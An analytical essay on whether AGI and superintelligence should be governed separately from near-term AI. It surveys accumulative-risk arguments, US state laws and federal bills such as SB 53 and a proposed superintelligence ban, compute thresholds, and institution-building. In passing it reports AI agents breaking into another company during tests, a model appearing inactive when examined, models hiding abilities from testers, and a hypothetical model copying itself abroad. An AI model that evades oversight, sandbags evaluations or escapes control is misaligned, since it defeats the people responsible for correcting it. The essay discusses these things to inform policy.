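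Researchers usually treat the smaller harms as a separate category. Kasirzadeh cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said his fears about existential risk differed from the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is correct, the kinds of harm Gebru studies could be an early stage of what Hinton fears.

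Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. One strand of it goes like this:

1. Homes fill up with internet-connected devices such as refrigerators and mirrors, and criminals break into them to steal identities and spy on people.
2. The criminals join the hijacked devices into botnets, which are networks of machines that an attacker controls together.
3. AI allows the botnets to act with some independence. They flood the computers of power grids and communication networks with traffic until these stop working.
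4. One failure overloads other parts of the system, which fail in turn.
5. Other AI harms have already weakened the society. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake content has made it hard for people to agree on what is true. The next shock is more than it can recover from.

The steps up to the attacks on the grid come from her scenario, and the spreading failures and final collapse are based on her general account of how complex systems break down. In that account, the outcome depends on whether repair keeps up with damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 10 a year to disruptions and regains 8. After 20 years it has 60 points. Suppose also that it can't recover once it falls below 40. A 30-point shock at the start would have left it with 70 points, but the same shock now leaves it with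 30, too few to recover. A rule that cut the yearly damage from 10 points to 7 would have prevented the decline.

So a government that takes this hypothesis seriously has a reason to regulate today's AI even if it cares only about extreme risk. It could require better security in household devices, break up botnets, and pay for backup power, all without knowing when or whether AGI will arrive.

The weakest step in the argument for accumulative risk is the last one, from accumulated harms to permanent collapse. Countries have recovered from blackouts, recessions and wars, so anyone who makes the argument has to explain why they would not recover from the harms of AI. Kasirzadeh says that a society could recover from particular disruptions while becoming more fragile overall, but she leaves it to other work to locate the critical threshold. Without an estimate of that threshold, a regulator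 can't tell whether a given harm is bringing society closer to collapse. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their priorities roughly match her emphasis on accumulating harms. They consider such harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

Even if Kasirzadeh is right, not every rule for near-term AI protects against extreme risk. She says herself that not all social harms have existential implications. A verdict against a biased hiring tool may be just and useful without making the power grid any safer. She also adds a path to catastrophe without ruling out the familiar one, in which a superintelligence escapes. A society that had secured its devices and kept its citizens' trust would be better placed to survive that, but it would still need a way to prevent the escape.

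### The years in between

In 2020 Baum proposed common ground for the presentists and futurists he had described two years earlier. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* summarizes his medium-term hypothesis that there is an intermediate period in which AI matters to both camps. Presentists may care about this period because its AI is feasible or raises problems like today's, and futurists may care because it will influence the AI that comes later.

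The hypothesis is more plausible than it may sound, because the camps tend to judge AI by different qualities. People who discuss near-term AI emphasize how feasible a system is and how certain they are that someone will build it, while people who discuss long-term AI emphasize what it could do and how much it would change the world. One system can score highly on all of these. GPT-6 Astra is a good candidate, since it is already on sale and may endanger well-protected computers.

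Baum tested the hypothesis in four areas, with mixed results. Governance institutions tend to last, so those that governments create for near-term AI may still be operating in the medium term and affect what follows. Some military and national security organizations already pay attention to long-term AI and will probably continue to. But he was unsure whether collective action would carry over from one period to the next, or whether companies would have a financial reason to develop the forerunners of AGI. The doubt about companies looks weaker in 2026, because OpenAI sells a model that its president regards as AGI.

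For policy, the hypothesis favours work on problems that are close enough to study but not yet settled. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* makes a similar case using the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can't predict a technology's effects while it is young and often can't change them once they are obvious. The paper suggests that AI's possible effects over the next 5 to 15 years may be a "sweet spot" between these difficulties.

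That window may close soon. If the AI Futures Project is right that a self-improvement loop will begin within two to ten years, much of the time meant for preparation would come after the loop had started. People who agree that a period matters may also disagree about what to do in it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe the medium-term future of AI as their subject, yet the same essay has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. A presentist might want an auditor to check Astra for bias while a futurist wanted to keep it off the internet, and their shared interest in Astra would not help a regulator decide which to do first.

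### One system of oversight for both

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) accept that present and future harms differ but deny that regulators have to choose between them. They want oversight at every major stage of an AI system's life: design, training, deployment and any later fine-tuning (further training).

Their best example is red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. The same tests can show whether a model produces toxic text, how easily users can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. Once a law requires these tests to address present harms, legislators can amend it as new threats appear instead of writing a new one. Fear of catastrophe could also bring money and political support to laws that deal with discrimination and privacy as well.

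Applied to particular harms, this oversight would probably work unevenly.

| Harm | Would oversight at every stage reach it? |
|---|---|
| A hiring model learns from past decisions to prefer men | Mostly. Reviewers can examine the data and test the results, though an employer may introduce new bias later. |
| A chatbot gives users dangerous information | Mostly, if testers find the fault before release. |
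| Agents break into another company during internal tests | Only if someone supervises the tests themselves. |
| A model behaves well only while testers are watching | Unreliably, because passing the test proves little. |
| Criminals combine innocent-looking requests to commit fraud | Mostly not, because no single request looks harmful. |
| AI that works as intended replaces many workers | No. This calls for tax, training and welfare policy. |
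| A developer abroad ignores the rules | No, unless its own government cooperates. |

So governance of AI short of AGI has gaps too. Tokson and colleagues list mass unemployment among medium-term harms and say that current social frameworks are badly prepared for it. Inspecting models would not fix that lack of preparation.

For AGI, the gap in oversight during internal testing matters most. Tokson and colleagues include training among the stages that need oversight, but the government screening they describe would take place just before deployment, too late to have prevented the breach of Hugging Face. They also mention a system that learned to appear inactive when researchers were examining it. A red team might approve a model that did this more skilfully, even though that is the kind of model it most needs to stop.

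Tokson and colleagues see little reason to think that dealing with one kind of AI risk would interfere with dealing with another. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, and the clearest case is open models. Tokson and colleagues think laws on present harms might discourage open-source AI, and they count this as an advantage because regulators find it hard to control. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models because they spread power and help defenders, though they admit that openness could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. A legislature therefore has to choose between restricting open models, which makes the largest companies more powerful, and encouraging them, which gives up some control over who can run a dangerous system.

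A government could adopt many other policies without deciding whether AGI is a separate problem. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency rules, whistleblower protection, reporting of harmful incidents and more technical expertise in government, because these would help whatever AI turns out to be. But a government would have to decide before setting policy on open models or on licences for training.

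### Gradual change and sudden changes of tool

Arguments about the boundary often fail to separate whether AI's capabilities change gradually from whether the right tools for governing AI do. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capabilities have no threshold, governments might still need to change tools at some point, as they did when air traffic grew.

Pilots of slow aircraft can avoid one another by looking out of the window. Suppose a pilot can see another aircraft three miles away and needs 12 seconds to notice it, judge its course and turn. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 100 miles per hour each have 54 seconds before they meet. At 300 miles per hour each they have 18 seconds, and at 500 they have 11. Above 450 miles per hour the pilots no longer have time to react, even though nothing special happens to the aircraft at that speed. Telling pilots to look harder won't help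 much, so someone else has to keep the aircraft apart. In the United States, aircraft flying above 18,000 feet, where most jets cruise, generally need clearance from air traffic controllers.

Lawsuits, incident reports and software repairs depend on people noticing harm in time to stop or undo it. If models gradually become faster and better at concealing what they do, the time to respond could shrink until people can no longer correct harm afterwards and must rely on checks beforehand.

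The comparison does not show that AI has reached such a point or ever will. Better defences could give people more time, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, whereas pilots can't do much about their reaction times. Aviation regulators also had an easier job because an aircraft's height and speed are easy to measure, although the choice of 18,000 feet rather than 17,000 may be somewhat arbitrary. There is no equally simple way to measure how well a model can hide what it is doing.

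## Where do laws and bills of 2026 draw the line?

A law needs a trigger, a fact that determines when a company has to comply. American lawmakers have tried triggers based on what people use AI for, on the size of a model or its developer, and on what a model can do. Only triggers based on what a model can do can single out AGI or superintelligence, and the main American measures that single them out were still bills in early December 2026.

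### A ban on firing by AI alone

In September 2026 California banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone entirely to AI. The rule is based on what the software is used for, so it applies equally to a simple scoring program and the most capable model on the market.

A manager who approves a list of dismissals without reading it could claim to have taken part in the decision, so the rule's effect depends largely on how strictly officials and courts interpret it. But California can watch what employers do and tighten the wording. The rule would not apply to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing its agents and no employer was using them to make decisions about staff.

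### Duties for the largest developers

The table compares two state laws and three federal bills that apply to powerful models.

| Measure | Trigger | Main duty or power | Enforcer | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | State attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
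| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| House "kill switch" bill | A system capable of "catastrophic harm" | Government may order a shutdown | Department of Homeland Security | Bill |
| S. 2938 | Deployment of an advanced AI system | Take part in federal testing | Department of Energy | Bill |
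| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence for the ban, 10^25 operations for the pause | Stop development | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Bill |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are model-based rules. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. None of the duties in the table for California or New York requires a developer to get permission, so a company that publishes its framework and files its reports on time may go on to train a more powerful model.

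SB 53 covers much of what people fear from AGI without using AGI as a trigger. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes incidents in which a model evades its developer's control. The largest developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so the law covers some dangers that arise before a product exists.

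The reporting rules are narrower. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach of Hugging Face injured nobody. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute each of those conditions. A legislature that wanted to learn from minor failures before a major one would do better to require reports of any escape from a test environment.

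The revenue trigger spares small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with billions from investors and no revenue could train a model using more than 10^26 operations without having to publish a safety framework.

### The division that Congress is considering

Congress may take over the regulation of frontier model development from the states. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models but let them regulate models after deployment. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the restriction would last three years unless Congress renewed it,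 and that Trahan's office expected it to displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

This would give model-based rules to the federal government, which would supervise how companies build AI, and use-based rules to the states, which would supervise what people do with it. That division would not separate AGI from near-term AI. For example, one of the laws that Trahan's office expected to lose is a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, which matters for ordinary systems too.

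The draft became 11 bills. The FRONTIER Act, which covers catastrophic risk, would set duties according to what a system can do. Developers of the largest and most capable models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and let independent organizations review their work. Companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said Congress might combine the bills into one for a December vote.

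Two other bills deal more directly with loss of control. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that members of both parties introduced the shutdown bill in July and cited the Hugging Face breach. A shutdown order is useful against a model that officials can find and switch off, but it would come too late if the model had already copied itself elsewhere.

S. 2938, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would set up a federal testing programme and fine companies at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without complying. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the programme would have to assess artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines partly by the ability to operate autonomously for long periods. Under the bill's text on Congress.wiki, officials would also have to prepare options, including nationalization, in case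 superintelligence seemed likely to arise. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, they would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, based on what they learned from the tests. This follows the sequencing argument on a small scale, except that officials would gain experience with the most advanced models available instead of hiring software.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

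The bill that most clearly treats superintelligence as a separate problem comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat. Sanders announced it on 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). He and Casar introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

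The definition changed in between. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, an early summary covered systems whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. That is close to the usual definition of AGI. If that definition had become law and a court had agreed with OpenAI's president about Astra, OpenAI would have been selling an illegal product.

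The bill as introduced is narrower. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that its text covers two kinds of system:

- one that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks;
- one that is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

A system that only equalled people would no longer meet the first definition. Most writers use "superintelligence" only for AI that *far* exceeds people, but the bill requires no particular margin. It is also unclear from the published summaries which people the system should be compared with. Some models already on sale might qualify if the comparison is with an average adult, but if it is with the best specialist in every field, a system could be extremely dangerous long before it qualified.

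The second definition partly closes that gap because it doesn't depend on breadth. It would cover a system that could design and release a deadly virus even if the system were useless at law or accounting.

Under the bill, a court could force a company to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years for recklessly breaking the law. In a release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors compare this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

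The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. Stan reports that the pause would begin at once and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

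The pause would end with an event rather than on a set date, so its length would depend heavily on politics. A president who disliked it could staff the department quickly and approve weak rules, while a Senate that wanted it to continue could refuse to confirm the department's leaders. The sponsors could reduce both problems by writing minimum safety standards into the bill and setting a date on which Congress must vote on whether to extend the pause.

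The bill's chances are poor for now. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that both versions were still in committee after the November elections. They will expire when the current Congress ends in January, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce them. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the next Congress, but overriding a presidential veto usually takes about 290 and 67 votes. Trump has told the UN that his government will "only encourage superintelligence". Some in Congress also resist new institutions. Lau and colleagues say that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against even a special House panel on AI because it might take over some of their work.

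### What 10^25 operations would cover

Researchers commonly estimate the computation that goes into training a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a developer builds a model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training it on 15 trillion tokens, the pieces of text it learns from, takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the bill's threshold. Training it on 20 trillion takes about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over. The second model will probably be somewhat better, but there is no abrupt change at the threshold.

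The threshold is still useful because a developer can work out how much computation a run will use before training begins. A run of this size is also hard to hide. It would take about 29 days in a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a realistic rate for a good chip of 2023. An inspector could check the developer's estimate against the number of chips and how long they ran.

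But 10^25 is low by the standards of 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is twice the bill's threshold, so the pause would cover models trained at a scale developers had reached by 2023. GPT-4's total is also a fifth of California's threshold, so a new developer that trained a model with that many operations today would have no duties under SB 53. The EU's AI Act also uses the bill's figure of 10^25.

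Few people would now call GPT-4 a threat to humanity. But a company that wanted to build a model of that size to answer customers' questions would have to wait for the new department, even if the model could do no more than older chatbots.

The best defence of the low threshold is that developers have learned to do more with the same computation. If the amount needed for a given ability halves every year, the same invented rate as before, a run of 10^25 operations in 2026 achieves what would have taken 8 × 10^25 in 2023, or four times what GPT-4 needed. A threshold that looks too strict judged against old models may therefore be about right for new ones.

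Over time, though, the same trend undermines any fixed threshold, because developers become able to build the models it was meant to catch while staying below it. A training threshold also leaves out the computation used to run a model, although a weaker model may solve harder problems if it has more time. And a small system that only finds flaws in software might be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements.

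SB 53 deals with part of this by having a state agency recommend changes to the law's definitions every year. That seems better than fixing a number in a statute and relying on Congress to remember to revise it.

### Why not test for superintelligence directly?

If compute is such a rough measure, a legislature might prefer to test what models can do. The main difficulty with using such tests to ban development is that a model can't be tested until it exists, and by then the developer has already done what the law forbids. Developers can forecast a model's abilities from smaller versions, but they could be wrong, and a jury would have to decide whether they were reckless or just unlucky.

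The results also depend on how the tester sets up the test. Astra received two scores on ARC Prize's puzzles, one above 80% and one below, so a law with that threshold would have classified the same model in two ways on the same day. A model that recognized the test might also hide its abilities, and a developer facing dissolution would have little reason to search hard for them.

The bill's second definition is even harder to test, because nobody can let a system try to disempower humanity to find out whether it could. Testers would have to use substitutes, such as checking whether the system resists shutdown in a simulation or can break into a well-protected computer. Experts could agree on the results and still disagree about whether the system could overthrow a government.

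Supporters of the bill can reply that courts routinely apply vague standards, as when juries decide whether a driver was careless without any numerical test. But American courts expect a criminal law to give fair warning of what it forbids, and a sentence of up to 20 years makes that more important. It would help if the department published a list of specific abilities a model must not have. The sponsors have already named some, including subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks. According to Stan, the bill's summary also treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign.

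Such a list would make the law easier to apply, but it would also extend the law to less capable models, because a model can break into computers without being superintelligent, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Officials enforcing the list would spend their time on models that companies already have, and the ban on superintelligence would mostly serve to state the rules' purpose.

Compute thresholds and testing work better together than either does alone. A compute threshold is an easy way to decide which developers officials should examine, and tests are a better basis for deciding what those developers may do. The charter system could work like this once the pause was over. The pause is the weakest part of the bill, because it would stop every project above the threshold before anyone had tested anything.

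### "Super intelligence" at the White House

The executive branch has relied on voluntary measures. In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which creates a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. This gives officials a chance to find problems early, but a company can decline, and a later president can revoke the order.

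On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Outside audits could still be useful if the companies published the results, since customers and investors might react to bad results.

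A week before the accord, Trump told the UN that federal documents would from then on say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," because he thought the word "artificial" made intelligence sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* remarks that he seemed unaware that superintelligence had a specific meaning. Under his instruction, the term would also cover a program that sorts résumés for a federal agency, so the accord's name may not mean that the government has recognized superintelligence as a special problem.

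The United States used the same vocabulary on 25 September, when it announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China's statement the next day called this the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Talks between the two leading AI powers could become the start of an agreement on superintelligence under either name, but so far the American name is not evidence that the two countries have agreed to treat superintelligence separately from other AI.

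OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 is closer to the real issue, because it would limit how capable models become. In 2023 the company's leaders had suggested limiting how much capability could grow each year. Either kind of limit would need a measure of capability that developers and governments accepted, and the trouble with testing applies to both. OpenAI also has an interest in where the limit is set, since a limit near the level of its own best model would prevent rivals from overtaking it. That interest is a reason to let someone else choose the limit, though not to reject the idea.

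### Separate in law, in institutions or only in name?

American states now treat the largest models differently from other AI, but they don't treat AGI differently from other large models. SB 53 gives OpenAI the same duties whether or not Astra is AGI. This helps in that the law can apply before anyone settles what AGI is, and it already covers models that might escape control. But the duties don't become much stricter as models become more dangerous, so a developer close to superintelligence would mainly have to write reports about it.

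The laws and bills separate AGI from near-term AI less clearly when they assign responsibility to institutions. California gave its new work to its emergency services office and attorney general. New York put its new office inside a department that supervises banks and insurers. The Great American AI Act would give a firm legal basis and $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that already evaluates many kinds of AI. Only the Sanders and Casar bill would create a department to prevent superintelligence.

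Governments have also endorsed the opposite approach. According to Forkast, all members of the G20, a group of major economies, supported principles in September that advise against new regulators for AI and recommend using each sector's existing rules. Michael Kratsios said policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem". This advice is sensible for most technologies, but it assumes existing regulators can handle the new one.

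The UK is in a similar position. It has a superintelligence bill, but the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. Dealing with AGI therefore falls, for now, to institutions that governments built for other purposes.

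## How could democratic governance of today's AI prepare institutions for AGI?

If an AGI emergency came soon, institutions that already exist would have to deal with it. The sequencing argument, that governing near-term AI would prepare them for it, has four premises:

1. Governing near-term AI creates useful assets, such as skilled staff and legal powers.
2. Those assets last until AGI arrives.
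3. They also help with governing AGI.
4. Governments could not build them as well or as quickly later.

Someone who is 80% confident in each of the four premises, and treats them as independent, should be about 41% confident that all four hold (0.8^4). But the premises may hold for some assets and fail for others, so it is better to examine each asset separately.

### What "democratic" means

Elizabeth Seger and her co-authors distinguish four meanings of democratizing AI: letting more people use it, letting more people help develop it, sharing its profits, and giving more people a say in how to govern it. The sequencing argument concerns the last of these. A company that gives away a chatbot lets more people use AI but may still make every decision about the next model itself.

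Democratic governance usually combines elected legislatures that make the rules, courts that hear challenges to them, and ways for the public to take part between elections. A policy can have only some of these. For example, an elected president signed the White House accord with six AI companies, but Congress did not vote on it and no court can enforce it.

A security agency could acquire technical staff, company information and even broad legal powers with very little public involvement. Democracy mainly adds a reason for people to accept the agency's decisions and a way to correct its mistakes.

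### Five assets in an emergency

Suppose a developer discovers on a Friday evening that a model in testing has copied itself to rented computers in three countries and is breaking into other computers. The developer tells its government. What officials can achieve by Monday depends largely on what they already have in place.

Institutions would first need technical staff who could judge whether the developer's account was plausible and which computers to isolate. A regulator that examines hiring software has to employ people who can design tests, read technical records and notice when a company has tested only the easy cases. Those skills would help, but measuring whether a program favours men does not teach someone to trace a model through a network, so the agency would also need security specialists.

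Staff also leave, especially when AI companies pay much more. Suppose an agency hires 40 specialists a year and loses a quarter of its existing staff each year. It will have about 122 after five years and can never have more than 160. If better pay or more interesting work cut the yearly loss to a tenth, it would have about 164 after five years and could eventually approach 400. Starting early therefore helps much less if the agency can't keep the people it trains.

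Officials would also need to know what the model can do and who has copies of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Lawsuits, audits and reporting duties over near-term AI give officials practice at reading company records and give companies a reason to keep good ones. But a law on hiring tools mostly helps officials learn how employers use software, not what a laboratory is training. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours and wants much stricter AI rules, lists questions he thinks Congress should make AI companies answer under oath, including which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training now and how much compute they are using. If officials had to start by asking those questions on Friday evening, getting the answers would take much of the weekend.

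Someone would then need the legal power to make data centres disconnect the computers. Legislatures create such powers in ordinary statutes, and courts determine their limits when companies challenge them. Officials can use a power more confidently if a court has already upheld it. Stix (2021) points out in *Foundations for the Future* that governments in a sudden crisis often turn to existing institutions and legal texts because that is quicker than creating new ones.

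Whether a legal power over today's AI would also cover AGI depends on its wording. A power to stop employers from using discriminatory software wouldn't let officials stop a laboratory from testing a dangerous AGI, but a power to suspend any AI system that poses a serious danger could cover both. The broader wording would make the law much more useful for AGI, though officials could also abuse it more easily. Under either version, officials would need help from foreign governments to shut down computers in other countries.

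An agency's emergency order might shut down a service that hospitals and banks rely on. People are more likely to tolerate this if the agency has public legitimacy, meaning they accept its right to decide even when they dislike the decision. An agency can earn legitimacy through years of handling ordinary complaints fairly, explaining its decisions and obeying courts that overrule it. But an agency that handled those complaints badly would enter the emergency with less public trust than a new agency would.

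After the weekend the government would probably want new laws, and it would need votes to pass them. Campaigns over near-term AI can bring unions, civil rights groups, parents and legislators into political coalitions, so that they know whom to call and which compromises the others will accept. Opponents build coalitions too. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes Leading the Future, a political network supported by prominent Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The network announced about $100 million in backing in August 2025, and its affiliated groups have supported candidates from both parties.

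Of the five assets, technical staff and legal powers would carry over most clearly from near-term AI to AGI, if the staff stay and the legislature words the powers broadly. Coalitions are less certain to carry over, because people who united over hiring tools may disagree about what to do with a model that escapes.

### Agreement without a shared reason

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who study AI governance, proposed holding such a coalition together through an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people support the same policy but disagree about the reasons for it. Governments with very different philosophies agreed on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. Stix and Maas recommend this approach when the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent.

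One of their examples is policy against AI-generated disinformation. People who worry about near-term AI may want to protect the next election, while those who worry about AGI may fear that a society unable to agree on basic facts would respond badly to AGI.

A whistleblower law could work the same way if it protected any employee who told a public official about a serious danger from AI. An employee of a software company could report that the company had hidden evidence of racial bias in a hiring tool, and an engineer at a laboratory could report that a model had evaded its controls. Supporters of the law would not have to agree on which report mattered more.

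The parties might have to agree later, for example if the office that received the reports had a thousand of them and only ten investigators, and someone had to decide which to read first. Stix and Maas acknowledge that these agreements can be brittle, because the parties never establish where their agreement ends. They also warn against agreeing only on a vague principle, such as that developers should act responsibly. That would hide the disagreement without producing a policy.

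For the sequencing argument, this means a coalition can help with AGI before all its members care about it, though the coalition may split over some AGI policies. For example, a union that campaigned for whistleblowers might oppose a pause on training if its members built data centres.

### Preparing before the problem is clear

In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the political scientist Allan Dafoe made a related case for building up the field of AI governance. He argues that a company head, a general or a diplomat will at some point have to make an important decision about advanced AI, and that research done beforehand can help even if nobody can predict what the decision will be.

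Dafoe contrasts two models of research. In the product model, people fund research to answer a particular question, as they fund vaccine research to get a vaccine. In the field-building model, which he prefers for AI governance, research is valuable mostly because the people who do it become more competent, gain credibility, get to know one another and train their successors. He estimates that these benefits make up perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research, but the figure is his own judgement and would be hard to check.

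He expects any detailed plan for international control of AI written many years ahead to fail, because too much depends on which governments are strong, what they fear and how the technology works. But people who have tried to write one will understand the difficulties better when a real plan is needed. He cites the failed attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946, which depended on individual personalities and technical details that nobody could have known long before.

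This supports the claim that some assets take time to build. Whether near-term AI is the best place to build them depends on where the danger lies, and Dafoe describes several possibilities. If the main danger is one superintelligent system that improves itself quickly, the most valuable experts are those who know the few companies likely to build it. If AI is more like steam power or electricity, the danger could come from shifts in military power, greater inequality or cheap surveillance. Existing social institutions and experience with ordinary AI policy would then matter more. Dafoe thinks the uncertainty justifies investing in both kinds of expertise.

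### Stix's design criteria

Expertise needs somewhere to work. Stix sets out three things that the founders of a new AI institution have to decide:

- its purpose, or what it is for;
- its geography, which covers who its members are and where it has authority;
- its capacity, which includes both its infrastructure and its staff.

She discusses purpose in the most detail and describes four roles, using an imaginary European AI Agency as her example. The table applies them to the emergency described above.

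| Role | Ordinary work | Possible use in the emergency | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Helps governments or agencies work together | Passes warnings between the three countries | A large membership can slow it down |
| Analyser | Collects and interprets information | Assesses what the model can do | It depends on others for information that isn't public |
| Developer | Writes policies that governments are likely to adopt | Has emergency measures ready | It needs independence from the election cycle to look far ahead |
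| Investigator | Checks whether companies and governments obey the rules | Inspects the developer's records | It has little to do until binding rules exist |

One institution could combine several of these roles. A regulator of AI in hiring would mainly investigate, and would have to learn much of the other work before it could handle AGI.

Stix observes that institutions are difficult to change once they exist, and that founding a new one may be quicker and cheaper than altering an old one. These points complicate the sequencing argument because, if they hold, a government might do better to create a specialized AGI body than to wait for its hiring regulator to grow into one.

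A supporter of the sequencing argument could respond by designing the first institution so that it can expand. Even if it began by overseeing AI tools used in hiring, its founding law could let it examine any AI system, employ security specialists and inspect laboratories. That seems a sensible precaution, but a legislature that took it would already be preparing for AGI, so it could not claim to be leaving AGI until later.

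### Radical optionality

A government could also build capacity for AGI without regulating present harms at all. Winter and Bullock recommend a version of this in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to prepare to regulate transformative AI while avoiding heavy rules in the short term. They define transformative AI as AI that could change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

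They start from the possibility that such AI will arrive within about ten years. They think its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, but that nobody knows when it will come or how best to govern it. They also expect its military uses to require some regulation eventually, and institutions to take a long time to build. If they are right, waiting for certainty could leave a government without the means to act, and strict rules now could be the wrong ones or drive developers abroad.

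They recommend six kinds of measure:

- reporting duties that tell governments what the leading developers are doing;
- protection for employees who report dangers;
- secure ways to share information with allies;
- legal definitions that officials can update faster than a statute;
- the capacity to test models before release;
- standards, voluntary at first, for protecting model weights from theft.

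Winter and Bullock say these measures would place only negligible burdens on companies, and taxpayers would bear most of the cost. That is probably true of protecting whistleblowers and sharing information. It is less clear for testing, which they say may include mandatory government tests, because even a few weeks' delay can be expensive for a company in a close race.

A government could adopt all six and still have no law against biased hiring software. The sequencing argument relies on institutions learning from such laws, so radical optionality is a serious rival to it. If governments can hire experts and demand information about advanced AI directly, they should start early because these abilities take years to build, but that doesn't give them a reason to start by regulating hiring tools.

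The sequencing argument is stronger for assets that improve with use. Testers can practise on models without any legal prohibitions in place, but inspectors who have never issued an order don't know how companies will try to avoid one, and lawyers can't be sure how far an unused power extends. The public would also have little reason to trust an agency that had only collected reports. Radical optionality therefore seems better for building up technical staff and gathering information about the leading developers, while acting on the sequencing argument seems better for building legitimacy and legal powers that courts have already tested.

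Another problem with radical optionality is that Winter and Bullock would hold back restrictions until the need for them became clear, and by then even a well-prepared government might be too late. They could reduce this risk by specifying in advance which test results would trigger which restrictions.

The two approaches are compatible, since a government could adopt all six measures and still enforce discrimination law. But officials with a limited budget would have to decide whether their next ten specialists should examine hiring tools or unreleased models.

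### The American votes of November 2026

The claims about legitimacy and coalitions depend partly on how voters behave, and the November 2026 votes in the United States provided some evidence. People voted on the data centres that AI companies need and elected a new Congress. If the sequencing argument is right about coalitions, political action on a local problem should help build support for rules on advanced AI.

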